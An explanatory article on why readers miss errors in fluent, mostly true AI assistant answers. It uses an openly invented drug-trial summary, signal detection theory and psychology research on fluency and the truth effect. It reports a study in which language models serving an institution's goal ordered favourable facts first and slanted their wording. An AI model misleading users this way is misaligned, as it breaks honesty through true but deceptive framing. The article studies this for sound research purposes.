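# Detecting Errors in Fluent, Mostly True Answers from AI Assistants

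## What an embedded error is

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in fluent prose, and a few paragraphs can contain dozens of factual statements. Even when nearly all of them are true, the reader can come away with a false belief. One statement may be wrong, or the true statements may come in a misleading order, leave out something important or suggest a cause that the evidence does not support. Researchers in computer science, psychology and communication study how often readers and fact-checking programs notice such errors.

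Embedded errors may well get past readers more easily than crude inventions do, as many people think. A May 2026 Axios news article, *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, states as fact that obvious inventions are easy to catch while "mostly correct summaries" slip past users, but it includes no measurement comparing the two.

### The Velorin trial

An invented example helps to keep the different kinds of error apart. Velorin is a made-up drug for heart failure, and a user asks an assistant to summarise the trial that tested it. The full record of the trial consists of twelve claims, a claim being one checkable statement within a longer answer. Eight of them are events, listed here in the order in which they happened:

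1. The sponsor registered the trial, with hospital admissions as the main outcome.
2. Clinics enrolled 600 patients.
3. A computer assigned half of the patients at random to Velorin and half to a placebo.
4. The patients started treatment.
5. The sponsor reviewed the interim data.
6. The sponsor changed the main outcome to a symptom score.
7. Follow-up ended.
8. The sponsor published the results.

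The other four are fixed facts, with no place in the sequence:

9. Velorin is a tablet that patients take once a day.
10. Symptom scores improved more on Velorin than on the placebo.
11. Nausea affected 12% of the patients on Velorin.
12. Deaths did not differ between the groups: 21 patients died in each.

The assistant could get this summary wrong in at least four ways.

| Version | Change to the record | True claims, out of those stated | Type |
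|---|---|---|---|
| A | Puts nausea at 2% instead of 12% | 11 of 12 | Embedded error |
| B | Tells claim 6 before claim 5 | 12 of 12 | Narrative distortion |
| C | Leaves out claim 12, on deaths | 11 of 11 | Narrative distortion |
| D | Replaces claim 10 with "Velorin cured every patient" | 11 of 12 | Blatant fabrication |

Version A contains an embedded error, which is a false claim surrounded by true and relevant ones. It is also a half-truth, a message that combines something true with something false or unsupported. Nothing in the summary shows that the figure is wrong, so a reader would have to look up the record to find the error.

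Version D contains a blatant fabrication, which is an invented claim that conflicts with common knowledge or with the rest of the answer. D's claim conflicts with both. Heart failure drugs do not cure everyone who takes them, and the same summary reports 21 deaths among the patients on Velorin. Versions A and D each contain one false claim and eleven true ones, so counting true claims gives both versions the same score. But a reader can catch D's error without consulting another source, which is not the case for A's.

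Every sentence in Version B is true, but readers normally assume that events described without dates happened in the order they are given. "The board met and she resigned", for example, suggests that she resigned after the meeting. A reader of B will therefore tend to believe that the sponsor chose the symptom score before looking at any data, when in fact the sponsor had already looked. This matters because a sponsor that has seen the data can pick whichever measure makes the drug look best. Suppose that a worthless drug has a 5% chance of looking effective on any one measure. With ten independent measures, the chance that it looks effective on at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

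Version C is true but doesn't mention deaths. A reader who learns that a heart failure drug eased symptoms may assume that it also helped patients live longer. Other readers will form no view on deaths, which leaves them uninformed rather than misled. Versions B and C are both cases of narrative distortion, in which an answer can lead readers to a false belief through order, omission, emphasis or implied cause, even if every claim in it is true.

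*RCMN* (Yi, 2026), a study of misleading public statements that professional fact-checkers had investigated, describes a post with accurate figures for one US measure of poverty. The post gave too little weight to the pandemic and to temporary relief programmes, so readers would gather that Donald Trump's policies reduced poverty and Joe Biden's increased it. Most of the misleading cases in Yi's dataset relied on unsupported inference, exaggeration, omission, wrong context or misattribution, while a minority were outright fabrications. Fact-checkers choose what to investigate, so these proportions may not carry over to answers from AI assistants.

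*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) provides more direct evidence that language models can distort in this way, keeping the facts but slanting the account. The study used 160 scenarios, each with three facts in favour of a decision and three against it. Twelve model configurations summarised the facts twice, once under neutral instructions and once on behalf of an institution with a goal such as raising enrolment. The goal hardly changed which facts the models included, but the share of pairs in which the favourable fact came before the adverse one rose by about 4 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. The wording also shifted in the institution's favour, in the way that "just $8,900" makes a maximum cost of $8,900 sound minor. The study scored the texts but did not test what readers believed afterwards, and putting good news first is a milder distortion than reversing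 two events.

### What "hallucination" covers

The usual word for an AI error is "hallucination". Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to machine translation, where researchers used it for translations that had nothing to do with the source text. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even if the passage was true. As language models became more capable, the word came to include fluent statements that are false about the world, with or without a source document.

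Researchers have never settled on a meaning for "hallucination". Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reviewed papers on text models from five leading conferences, all with "hallucination" in the title. Only 35% of the papers defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors. Of these, 23 thought the field should separate hallucination from answers in which a model admits doubt, and four said they had done so in their own work.

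Liu and colleagues propose a definition that is easy to apply. An answer contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false according to a chosen reference, which for a summary is the source document. With the Velorin record as the reference, A qualifies because of the nausea figure and D because of the universal cure. B and C do not qualify, since all their claims are true. The definition is all-or-nothing, so A gets the same verdict as a summary with twelve false claims.

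Whether an evaluator finds B false depends on which claims they list from it. They would mark it false if they listed the implied claim that "the sponsor changed the outcome before reviewing the data", but would pass it every time if they listed only what the sentences state. Liu and colleagues leave this choice to whoever designs the evaluation. C is even harder to catch this way because it omits a result, so there is no claim to list.

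D is harder to classify under narrower definitions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, but few readers would find a universal cure for heart failure plausible. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by treating plausibility as confidence, so that a wrong response counts if it expresses no doubt. They argue that surface plausibility is useless as a criterion because current models are fluent by default, and that a confident error gives the reader no cue to check it. Under their definition, D belongs in the same category as A.

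None of these definitions covers a true but misleading answer unless the evaluator also counts implied claims. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) call a system narrowly truthful if it avoids stating falsehoods, and broadly truthful if it also avoids using true statements to mislead. B and C are truthful only in the narrow sense. Evans and colleagues want AI systems to be broadly truthful, but they based their proposed standards on the narrow sense because they thought the broad one was too vague to enforce.

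### Misleading and lying

An answer can be misleading without being a lie. On the traditional definition, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to make a statement that one believes to be false to another person, with the intention that the person believe it. Neither an omission nor a palter, which is a true statement intended to deceive, is a lie on this definition.

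Many philosophers use "mislead" for causing a false belief, with or without intent. The encyclopedia gives the example of Steffi, who tells Paul that there is a talk on "Lewis and the Christians" on Friday. She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis, so her true statement unintentionally gives him a false belief.

Rules for AI systems often have to deal with both ideas. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, says that by default the assistant should not mislead people (OpenAI, 2025). It then explains this in terms of intent, saying the assistant should not make "intentionally untrue statements" or deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. By that wording, Version C breaks the rule if the assistant left out the deaths on purpose, but nobody can tell from the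 summary whether it did.

The effect on the reader is much easier to establish. Yi defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence warrants, whether or not the individual statements are true, and records apparent intent separately. A simple experiment could test this for Version B. One group reads the events in their true order and another reads B. Both groups then say whether the sponsor had seen interim data when it changed the main outcome. If more people in the second group say no, B has misled them. This experiment measures their takeaway belief, meaning what a reader believes about the main question after reading, and doesn't require a theory of the assistant's intent.

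Evans and colleagues agree that the harm of a falsehood does not depend on whether an AI system "believes" it. But they prefer standards based on what a system said to standards based on the damage it did, because to assess damage an investigator would have to trace events well beyond the statement, and some victims never learn they were deceived. This is a good argument about regulation, but it has less force against an experiment in which people answer a question minutes after reading.

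### Why fluent prose can be wrong

A language model writes an answer in small pieces. It computes a probability for each possible next piece based on the text so far, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. It learns these probabilities by predicting the next piece in huge amounts of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false. Spelling and brackets follow consistent patterns, so mistakes with them disappear as models grow. A fact such as a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, and a model that has not learned it can still produce a correctly formatted date.

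Kalai and colleagues show that a model would make such errors even if its training text contained none. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear there exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training. Their proof does not depend on next-word prediction and covers models that reason or search for documents. Later training reduces the errors but does not remove them. They think this is because most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", which makes guessing the better strategy.

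Writing the Velorin summary is easier than recalling a birthday because the assistant can copy from the record. But if the assistant writes the wrong figure for nausea, the sentence will read just as smoothly, since "2%" and "12%" both fit.

### Three explanations for a missed error

If readers catch the false claim in D more often than the one in A, the presence of true claims cannot explain the difference, because D contains just as many as A.

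One possible explanation is that A's error is small. The nausea figure is off by ten percentage points, while D turns a modest benefit into a cure for everyone. Another is that A's error is plausible, since plenty of drugs cause nausea in 2% of patients. Large errors are often implausible, so size and plausibility are easy to confuse, but some large errors are plausible and some small ones are not. If claim 12 were replaced with "Velorin halved the number of deaths", the error would be large, and many readers would believe it. "The computer assigned 301 patients to each group" is off by only one patient per group, but it is impossible in a trial of 600.

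The remaining explanation is that the true claims around an error help to hide it. Readers may check less carefully after several statements they know are right, or they may have too much to check. If so, people should catch "nausea affected 2% of the patients" more often when they read it alone than when it is one of twelve claims in a summary.

Each explanation needs its own experiment. Researchers can test the effect of size by comparing small and large errors that readers find equally believable, and the effect of plausibility by comparing errors of the same size that differ in how believable they are. To find out whether embedding itself makes an error harder to see, they have to keep the false claim fixed and change the text around it. They also need a version of each text with the correct figure, because people who read a claim in isolation may be more suspicious and flag it whether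 or not it is wrong.

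## Why rare errors are missed: base rates and the cost of checking

A reader who has found an assistant right many times has good reason to check it less, and will then miss more of its errors. This is one way true claims could help hide a false one, even from a reader who is neither careless nor gullible. This effect depends on the base rate of errors, which is the share of the claims or answers a reader sees that are wrong.

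### How errors add up

Suppose that 98% of an assistant's claims are true and that errors occur independently. A reader can be fairly sure of any one claim. But the chance that all 40 claims in an answer are true is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, so about 55% of such answers contain at least one error. For a summary with twelve claims, like those of the Velorin trial, the chance of at least one error is about 22%.

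Real errors may not be independent. For instance, an assistant that misreads a source can get several claims wrong at once, so the same number of errors appears in fewer answers. In the extreme case, where every answer is either entirely true or entirely false, only 2% of answers contain an error.

A reader who looks up every claim in a 40-claim answer, at three minutes each, needs two hours. Such an answer contains 0.8 errors on average, so the reader spends two and a half hours for each error found. That may be worth it for a doctor deciding whether to prescribe Velorin, but hardly for someone merely curious about the drug.

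### The ideal checker

Most readers look up only the claims that seem suspicious. Signal detection theory, which Green and Swets set out for psychologists in 1966, describes how an ideal checker would decide which claims to flag.

In the simplest version of the theory, every claim arouses some amount of suspicion, expressed as a number. Suspicion averages 0 for true claims and a higher number, called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), for false ones. In both cases, it varies around the average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The value of d′ measures the checker's sensitivity, or how well their suspicion separates false claims from true ones. A checker with a d′ of 0 cannot tell the two apart. At a d′ of 1.5, their suspicion is useful, but the curves still overlap a good deal.

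The checker flags a claim when their suspicion of it exceeds some threshold. Lowering the threshold raises the hit rate (the share of errors they flag) but also the false alarm rate (the share of true claims they flag). Each false alarm has a downside, such as the time spent looking up a claim that turns out to be true.

To find the best threshold, let p be the share of claims that are false. Before reading a claim, the checker puts the odds that it is false at p/(1 − p). They then multiply these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often false claims arouse this much suspicion than true ones do. Flagging is worthwhile if the resulting odds, times the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. So the ideal checker flags a claim when

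likelihood ratio > ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

With these bell curves, a required likelihood ratio of L corresponds to a suspicion threshold of ln(L)/d′ + d′/2. The table gives the results for a checker with d′ = 1.5.

| Share of claims that are false | Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Required likelihood ratio | Threshold | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
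| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 77% | 23% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 9 | 2.21 | 24% | 1.3% |
| 1 in 50 | 1 | 49 | 3.34 | 3% | 0.04% |
| 1 in 50 | 49 | 1 | 0.75 | 77% | 23% |

The checker is equally perceptive in all four rows. In the third row, they miss almost every error because so few claims are false that even a fairly suspicious one is probably true. If 20 of 1,000 claims are false, a checker who kept the threshold at 0.75 would miss only four or five errors but would wrongly flag 222 true claims. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, accepting every claim is much better, since it produces only 20 mistakes. The ideal checker does only slightly better, averaging 19.8.

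In the last row, a miss is 49 times as harmful as a false alarm, which offsets the rarity of errors and returns the hit rate to 77%. Missing a rare error can therefore be rational for a reader with little at stake but a serious mistake for a reader of the same text with more to lose. The more careful reader needs patience, because only about one in fifteen of their flags will be a real error.

The same calculation suggests why rarity would help embedded errors escape detection more than it helps blatant fabrications. Suppose that a fabrication such as "Velorin cured every patient" has a d′ of 4. With equal costs, the ideal checker catches 98% of such errors when half of all claims are false and 85% when one in fifty is false. For the subtler errors in the table, the hit rate falls from 77% to 3%. When most claims are true, a modest difference in how often readers catch the errors in Versions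 A and D of the Velorin summary can therefore become very large.

### Do readers adapt to how much is true?

In *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation*, Orchinik, Martel and colleagues tested whether people adjust in this way when they read news headlines. Some participants saw a feed in which 80% of the headlines were true, and others saw one in which 80% were false. People made more errors on whichever type was rarer in their feed, so those who saw mostly true headlines were worse at spotting the false ones. The pattern appeared in a large preregistered survey experiment and again in a replication with incentives.

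The errors on the rarer type were also faster, as one would expect if people start out leaning towards "true" or "false" and sometimes answer before thinking much about the headline. A computational model of the participants' decisions supported this explanation. In the model, the difference came from their initial intuitions, which worked like a prior probability that a headline is true. Orchinik's MIT thesis, *Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments Shape Belief in Misinformation* (2024), also reports that these intuitions carried over into new environments. If the same happens with AI assistants, a user who learns to trust one on easy questions could keep trusting it when the questions get harder.

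Trust in a source affects other judgments too. In *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* (Orchinik, Rand and Bhui, 2024), repeating a headline raised belief in it more when the feed was mostly true than when it was mostly false.

Headlines are separate items, often about political subjects on which people already have opinions. *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* (Schmidt and Heck, 2026) used trivia statements, which are closer to the claims in an assistant's answer. In three experiments, either 30% or 70% of the statements were true. In the first, the researchers told the 170 participants the proportion before they began judging.

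The most relevant results are for false statements that participants had not seen earlier in the experiment and were unlikely to know about. Participants accepted 32%, 39% and 37% of these falsehoods in the three experiments when 30% of all statements were true, and 37%, 50% and 52% when 70% were true. The difference in the first experiment is small enough to be due to chance, but the other two are substantial.

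Participants in the mostly true condition also accepted more of the obscure statements that were true (62% against 48% in the third experiment). Participants' ability to tell true from false was therefore about the same in both conditions (d′ of roughly 0.3). An ideal checker with so little knowledge would accept nearly every obscure statement once they knew that 70% were true. Participants in the mostly true condition accepted far fewer than that, so they still rejected about half of the falsehoods.

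Altay and colleagues also found that varying the share of fake headlines from 17% to 83% did not affect how well people told true headlines from fake ones, according to *The news we use* (Webster, Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues, 2026), a review of 881 studies. Participants who saw more fake news did trust the media less and became overconfident about their ability to spot fakes. This is consistent with the theory, in which the base rate changes the threshold but not sensitivity.

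### Rare targets in visual search

The most extensive evidence comes from tasks in which people search images for a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in the laboratory in 2005. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in an artificial baggage-screening task, the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did. Trained radiologists and airport security officers also show the effect.

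People may also miss some types of target more often than others because those types are rarer. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a reader who watches for invented references might overlook a swapped date.

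Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, measured both misses and false alarms. Sixteen drivers watched dashboard camera clips, each lasting a third of a second, and reported whether they had seen a hazard such as a pedestrian in the road. They learned after each clip whether they were right. When half of the clips contained a hazard, they missed 18.2% of the hazards. When 4% did, they missed 39.7%, while their false alarm rate fell from 8.6% to 1.4%. Sensitivity did not change significantly, which suggests that the drivers had become less willing to report a hazard. In a further experiment with 32 people, the share of hazards missed rose from 36.6% at a prevalence of 10% to 56.9% at 1%.

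These misses are not excessive by the standard of the ideal checker, which would miss about half of the hazards if it had the sensitivity that the drivers showed at 4% prevalence and if misses and false alarms were equally bad. But on a real road, missing a pedestrian is far worse than braking unnecessarily.

People do take such costs into account, though probably not enough. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when those targets earned a larger reward, but that prevalence had a stronger effect than reward. In the driving task, half of the participants in the 1% and 10% experiment read a warning that people often miss rare events and should look out for them, but they did no better than the rest.

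Some misses may have causes other than a sensible threshold. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people on targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials and reached the conclusion in their paper's title, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that people also tend to end their search sooner when targets are rare. A reader who skims similarly loses some of the sensitivity that is held fixed in the calculation above.

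### Feedback and second opinions

The low-prevalence effect disappeared in the driving task when participants received no feedback after each clip. They then missed 26.6% of the rare hazards and 23.6% of the common ones, a difference that was not significant. They knew only that hazards would be "relatively rare", and without feedback they had little chance to learn how rare.

Feedback is not always necessary, however. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. The students got no feedback during the main task, but the researchers told them what proportion of the cells were cancerous. When that proportion was 10%, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. So a definite idea of the base rate, wherever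 people get it, may be enough to make them miss rare cases.

Users of AI assistants seldom get reliable feedback. They learn of an error only if they notice it or something goes wrong later, and they may count the errors they miss as correct answers. Such users tend to overestimate the assistant's accuracy and set their threshold even higher than the ideal checker would.

A second reader may not help much if both share the same bias. Epping and colleagues combined the students' judgments by majority vote, which usually reduces errors. If three people judge independently and each is right with probability q, their majority is right with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q), which is higher than q when q is above one half and lower when q is below it. Because the students missed more than half of the cancerous cells at 10% prevalence, majority votes missed even more of them, and larger groups did worse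 than smaller ones.

Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 people on a platform where users compete to label medical images. In every condition, 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. The researchers mixed in images that came with feedback and varied the share of those that were cancerous. When that share was also 20%, users who gave yes-or-no answers or probabilities missed about 35 to 40% of the cancerous cells among the unlabelled images. When it was 50%, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms. Image classifiers trained on the labels showed the same pattern, so a bias in the people who check data can carry over to the systems trained on it.

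This result fits earlier attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only method that worked was giving people short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback. That method, too, increased false alarms.

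### From hazards to false claims

A false claim may look exactly like a true one, as the nausea figure in Version A does, whereas a pedestrian in the road is easy to see once a driver looks in the right place. Unless a reader knows the trial or something about similar drugs, their d′ for this claim is zero. If they lower their threshold, they will flag more claims, but they will flag true and false ones at the same rate.

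To do better, readers have to look the figure up, and the rarity of errors also affects whether they do. Each search that confirms a claim gives them a reason not to bother next time. Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest something similar about drivers, who mostly learn that they did not need to brake. The experiments on headlines and trivia are closer to reading an assistant's answer than visual search is, but their participants were asked to judge isolated statements. People usually read an assistant's answer to learn something, and smooth prose might make them even less suspicious.

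Most misinformation experiments also present errors far more often than a good assistant would make them. Webster and colleagues found that 35.8% of the studies they reviewed used equal numbers of real and fake items, and only 8.1% used more real items than fake ones. The ideal checker in the table would catch 77% of the errors in a test with an equal mix, but only 3% in an answer where one claim in fifty is false.

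## Laboratory studies of fluency and stories

Psychologists were studying whether smooth prose makes people less critical decades before AI assistants existed. In their experiments, people accepted false statements that were easy to read, resembled something they knew, or belonged to a coherent story. These causes often occur together, but they lead to different mistakes, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

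### Ease of reading

Processing fluency is how easy a message feels to read and understand. Schwarz, Newman and Leach (2016) write in *Making the truth stick & the myths fade* that people judge a claim by asking whether others believe it, whether much evidence supports it, whether it fits their own beliefs, whether it makes a good story and whether its source is credible. They can research the answers carefully or rely on how easy the claim is to process, a shortcut called the fluency heuristic. A claim that is easy to process feels familiar and consistent with what they know, so it tends to meet all five criteria.

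Treating ease of processing as a sign of truth can be reasonable. Familiar statements are easier to process, so if true statements circulate more widely than false ones, ease is some evidence of truth. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, argued that people learn this connection from experience and can also learn the opposite. After a learning phase in which fluent statements tended to be false, participants judged fluent statements less true.

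Fluency is a poor guide to which claims in an AI assistant's answer are true, because a language model writes false claims as fluently as true ones. Fluency would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, so the ideal checker would ignore it when deciding which claims to flag. But readers who learned elsewhere to associate fluency with truth may still rely on it.

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested the heuristic by changing only the colour of the text. They showed 229 students 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white background, some in colours that stood out, such as red, and others in fainter colours, such as yellow. Students judged the fainter statements true at about the rate expected by chance, and the clearer ones significantly more often.

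The effect was tiny, with a d of about 0.13. Here d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, not the d′ of signal detection theory. With an effect this size, a random score from the higher group is higher than a random score from the lower group about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

Colour contrast also affects only how easily people can make out the words, whereas the fluency of an AI answer comes mostly from its wording and organisation. The experiment therefore provides only indirect evidence about how smooth prose affects readers.

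Ease of reading alone cannot explain why people would catch the error in Version D of the Velorin summary more often than the one in Version A. Fluency could help the wrong nausea figure in Version A go unnoticed, but "Velorin cured every patient", the error in Version D, is just as easy to read.

### Repetition

Repeating a statement makes it seem true more than printing it clearly does. In a typical experiment, people read obscure trivia statements and later rate the truth of those statements and some new ones. They tend to rate the repeated ones as more true, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first reported it in 1977.

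*The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) combined 51 studies. The effect size was 0.39 when comparing truth ratings of the same statement at the first and second encounter, and 0.50 when comparing repeated statements with new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) updated this work with 182 studies and 31,184 participants. It found signs that small studies with weak results were missing from the literature, and estimated an effect of 0.37 after correcting for this. The effect is therefore real but probably smaller than the older estimate of 0.50.

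The usual explanation for why repetition makes a statement seem truer is that people process the statement more easily and mistake that ease for a sign of truth. The rival referential theory holds that repetition strengthens the links between a statement's ideas in memory, so they seem to fit together better. Both theories may be right. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, which modelled people's response times, found that repetition made reading faster and gave people an initial lean towards answering "true". The size of the repetition effect is therefore a poor estimate of how much smooth prose alone makes a statement seem true.

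Repetition may explain why a reader believes the nausea figure more firmly later, though it cannot explain why they miss the error the first time they see it. If an assistant gives the figure in its opening paragraph and again in its conclusion, the reader sees it twice. Rewording it is unlikely to weaken the effect, since Ye and colleagues found that the effect was no smaller when studies repeated the gist of a statement in different words.

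#### Warnings and questions

Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020), in *Only Half of What I’ll Tell You is True*, noticed that many experiments warn participants that some statements are false, which rarely happens in everyday life. In their first experiment, 220 students read 36 trivia claims, half of them false. About half of the students were told before reading that half of the claims were false. Three to six days later, the students rated these claims and 36 new ones.

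Both groups accepted about 51% of the new claims. Students who had received no warning accepted 70% of the repeated claims, while those who had received one accepted 60%. In a second experiment, with 282 online participants and a delay of only 20 minutes, people who received no warning accepted 78% of the repeated claims. Those who were warned before they first read the claims and again before they rated them accepted 65%. A warning given only before the ratings made no difference.

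The warnings made people more sceptical of everything they had read earlier, much as a lower threshold for flagging claims would, but no better at telling true claims from false ones. A general warning probably could not have done more in these experiments, because the claims were obscure and participants had little knowledge to draw on.

Ye and colleagues found no reliable benefit from warnings across the whole literature. This is limited evidence against warnings because the studies they compared differed in many other ways, whereas Jalbert and colleagues assigned people to the warning at random. Many of the other studies also asked people to judge each statement's truth on the first reading, which may leave little for a warning to add.

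Judging truth on the first reading seems to weaken the illusory truth effect. The effect averaged 0.10 in studies that asked for such judgments, compared with 0.47 in studies where people just read or listened. A test that asks participants to check each claim as they go may therefore underestimate how gullible people are when they read an assistant's answer for information.

Turning statements into questions has a similar effect. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025), in *“Questioning” the truth effect*, ran three experiments with 100, 325 and 235 people. They used little-known facts, such as Bolivia having the world's largest lithium deposits. In the second and largest experiment, repetition raised belief much more when people had first read the sentences as statements (d = 1.04) than when they had first read them as questions (d = 0.31), even if the questions were reworded as statements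 for the rating. In the third experiment, which mixed the two forms, the effects were smaller and closer together (d = 0.31 for statements and 0.16 for questions).

One explanation is that a question makes people think of other possible answers. Mattavelli and colleagues found that repetition also increased certainty less for questions than for statements, which fits this idea but does not prove it. If the explanation is right, someone who reads "nausea affected 2% of the patients" and asks "did it?" would be less likely to accept the figure. They would be just as doubtful of a correct figure unless they looked it up.

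### Hard-to-read fonts

If fluency makes people less critical, hard-to-read text should make them more critical, but later studies have not supported an early experiment that suggested this. In that experiment, people solved more logic problems when the font was hard to read. FORRT's *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that the original effect was large (d = 0.64) but that a large replication project called Many Labs 2 found no effect (d = −0.03). A similar benefit for counterintuitive maths problems disappeared in an analysis that combined the original maths experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it.

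These failures weaken one part of the fluency account, the claim that difficult text prompts careful reasoning. They don't affect the finding that repetition makes statements seem truer, which has far more evidence behind it. Nor do they affect the separate claim that clear print slightly increases judged truth, since deciding whether Osorno is in Chile takes knowledge more than reasoning. The evidence still supports a modest tendency to believe what is easy to process, but it gives little reason to expect that making AI answers harder to read would lead people to check them better.

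One font effect has held up somewhat better. It concerns an error that people ought to be able to catch from memory.

### The Moses illusion

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people say "two". They fail to notice the wrong name even though they know the ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson described this in 1981, and it became known as the Moses illusion.

Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the detection of misleading questions*, found that a hard-to-read font helped people notice the error. With an easy-to-read font, 15 of 17 students answered "two", compared with 8 of 15 with the hard-to-read font. Allen, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of Fluency and the detection of misleading questions*, repeated the experiment online with 52 people. After they excluded one person who did not know about Noah, 23 of 25 people (92%) answered "two" with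 the easy-to-read font and 18 of 26 (69%) with the hard-to-read one.

Allen and colleagues reported this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.04). But Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small numbers, gives a p-value of about 0.075. The evidence for the font effect is therefore still weak.

The illusion itself is much clearer in these results. Across both fonts, 41 of the 51 people who knew that the ark was Noah's gave the wrong answer, even though the instructions included a warning, with an example, that some questions might have no correct answer.

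Erickson and Mattson traced the illusion to the overlap in meaning between Moses and Noah. Both are figures from the Hebrew Bible who receive instructions from God, and both have famous stories involving water. A reader who sees "animals", "each kind" and "ark" recalls the story of the flood and checks the question against it only roughly, so "Moses" seems to fit. Few people would answer "two" if the question were about Richard Nixon, because a twentieth-century president does not fit the story.

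The location of the error also matters. The question asks for a number, so people concentrate on finding one and treat the name as background. They could not do that if the question were who took the animals onto the ark.

A similar process could explain why someone who has read the full Velorin record might miss the error in Version A. They remember that a minority of patients had nausea, and 2% is a minority, so the figure seems right on a rough check. Even a rough check would be enough for them to notice the error in Version D, because "cured every patient" contradicts the modest improvement they remember. The 2% figure might be even harder to spot as background in a sentence about something else, such as "although 2% of patients had nausea, symptom scores improved".

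This explanation relies mainly on plausibility, but the true details around an error also make it harder to notice. The ark and the animals supply the story in which the name "Moses" seems to fit.

### Errors learned from fiction

People can also absorb errors that have little to do with the main subject of what they are reading. Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) had people read short stories in which characters made claims about the real world, some of them false. On a later general knowledge test, people were more likely to give a wrong answer if they had read it in a story.

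The readers learned the errors even though they knew the stories were fiction. Having too much to take in does not seem to explain this, since Marsh and Fazio found in 2006 that people learned errors even from stories that were fairly easy to process.

As in the Moses question, the false information was in the background. Someone following a plot has little reason to check a remark about geography. Similarly, a person who asks an assistant whether Velorin works may give little attention to the answer's figure for nausea, but remember it when a friend later asks about side effects.

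### False statements in a coherent report

Readers of fiction have to notice errors for themselves. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018) made the task much easier in *The Power of the Truth Bias* by telling people which statements were false.

In their first experiment, 74 students in Brussels listened to two crime reports. A man and a woman took turns reading each report, and the students knew that one of them read only true statements and the other only false ones. The seven false statements in one report made the crime seem worse, and those in the other made it seem less serious. The students then judged the two criminals, for example by proposing prison terms.

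The students should have ignored the false statements, but they judged the criminal more harshly when those statements had made the crime seem worse (d = 0.57). In a memory test, they also mistook false statements for true ones more often than true ones for false. Students who made more of these errors tended to show a greater difference in their judgments.

Half of the students had to count certain verbs while they listened. Earlier work by Gilbert and colleagues suggested that this distraction would make people more likely to believe the false statements. The distraction made memory worse in general but did not increase the false statements' effect on judgments, which was 0.48 for the distracted students. In a second experiment, 43 students read the reports aloud with true statements in green and false ones in red. The false statements again influenced their judgments, whether or not the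 students were distracted.

In both experiments, true statements outnumbered false ones, so the students might have defaulted to "true" when they were unsure. Pantazi and colleagues therefore ran a third experiment, also with 43 students, with equal numbers of true and false statements. The effects remained, although the memory bias was smaller than in the first experiment (0.35 compared with 0.52), so the imbalance may explain part of the bias but cannot explain all of it.

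In the fourth experiment, the most relevant to embedded errors, another 43 students read a short summary of each crime, followed by individual statements labelled "true" or "false". These students were no more likely to mistake false statements for true ones than the reverse. This suggests that a coherent report makes it harder to keep false statements apart from true ones. But the labels had also changed, from voices or colours to written words under each statement. The comparison is also between separate experiments, so it is weaker evidence than a single experiment that randomly assigned people to a report or a list.

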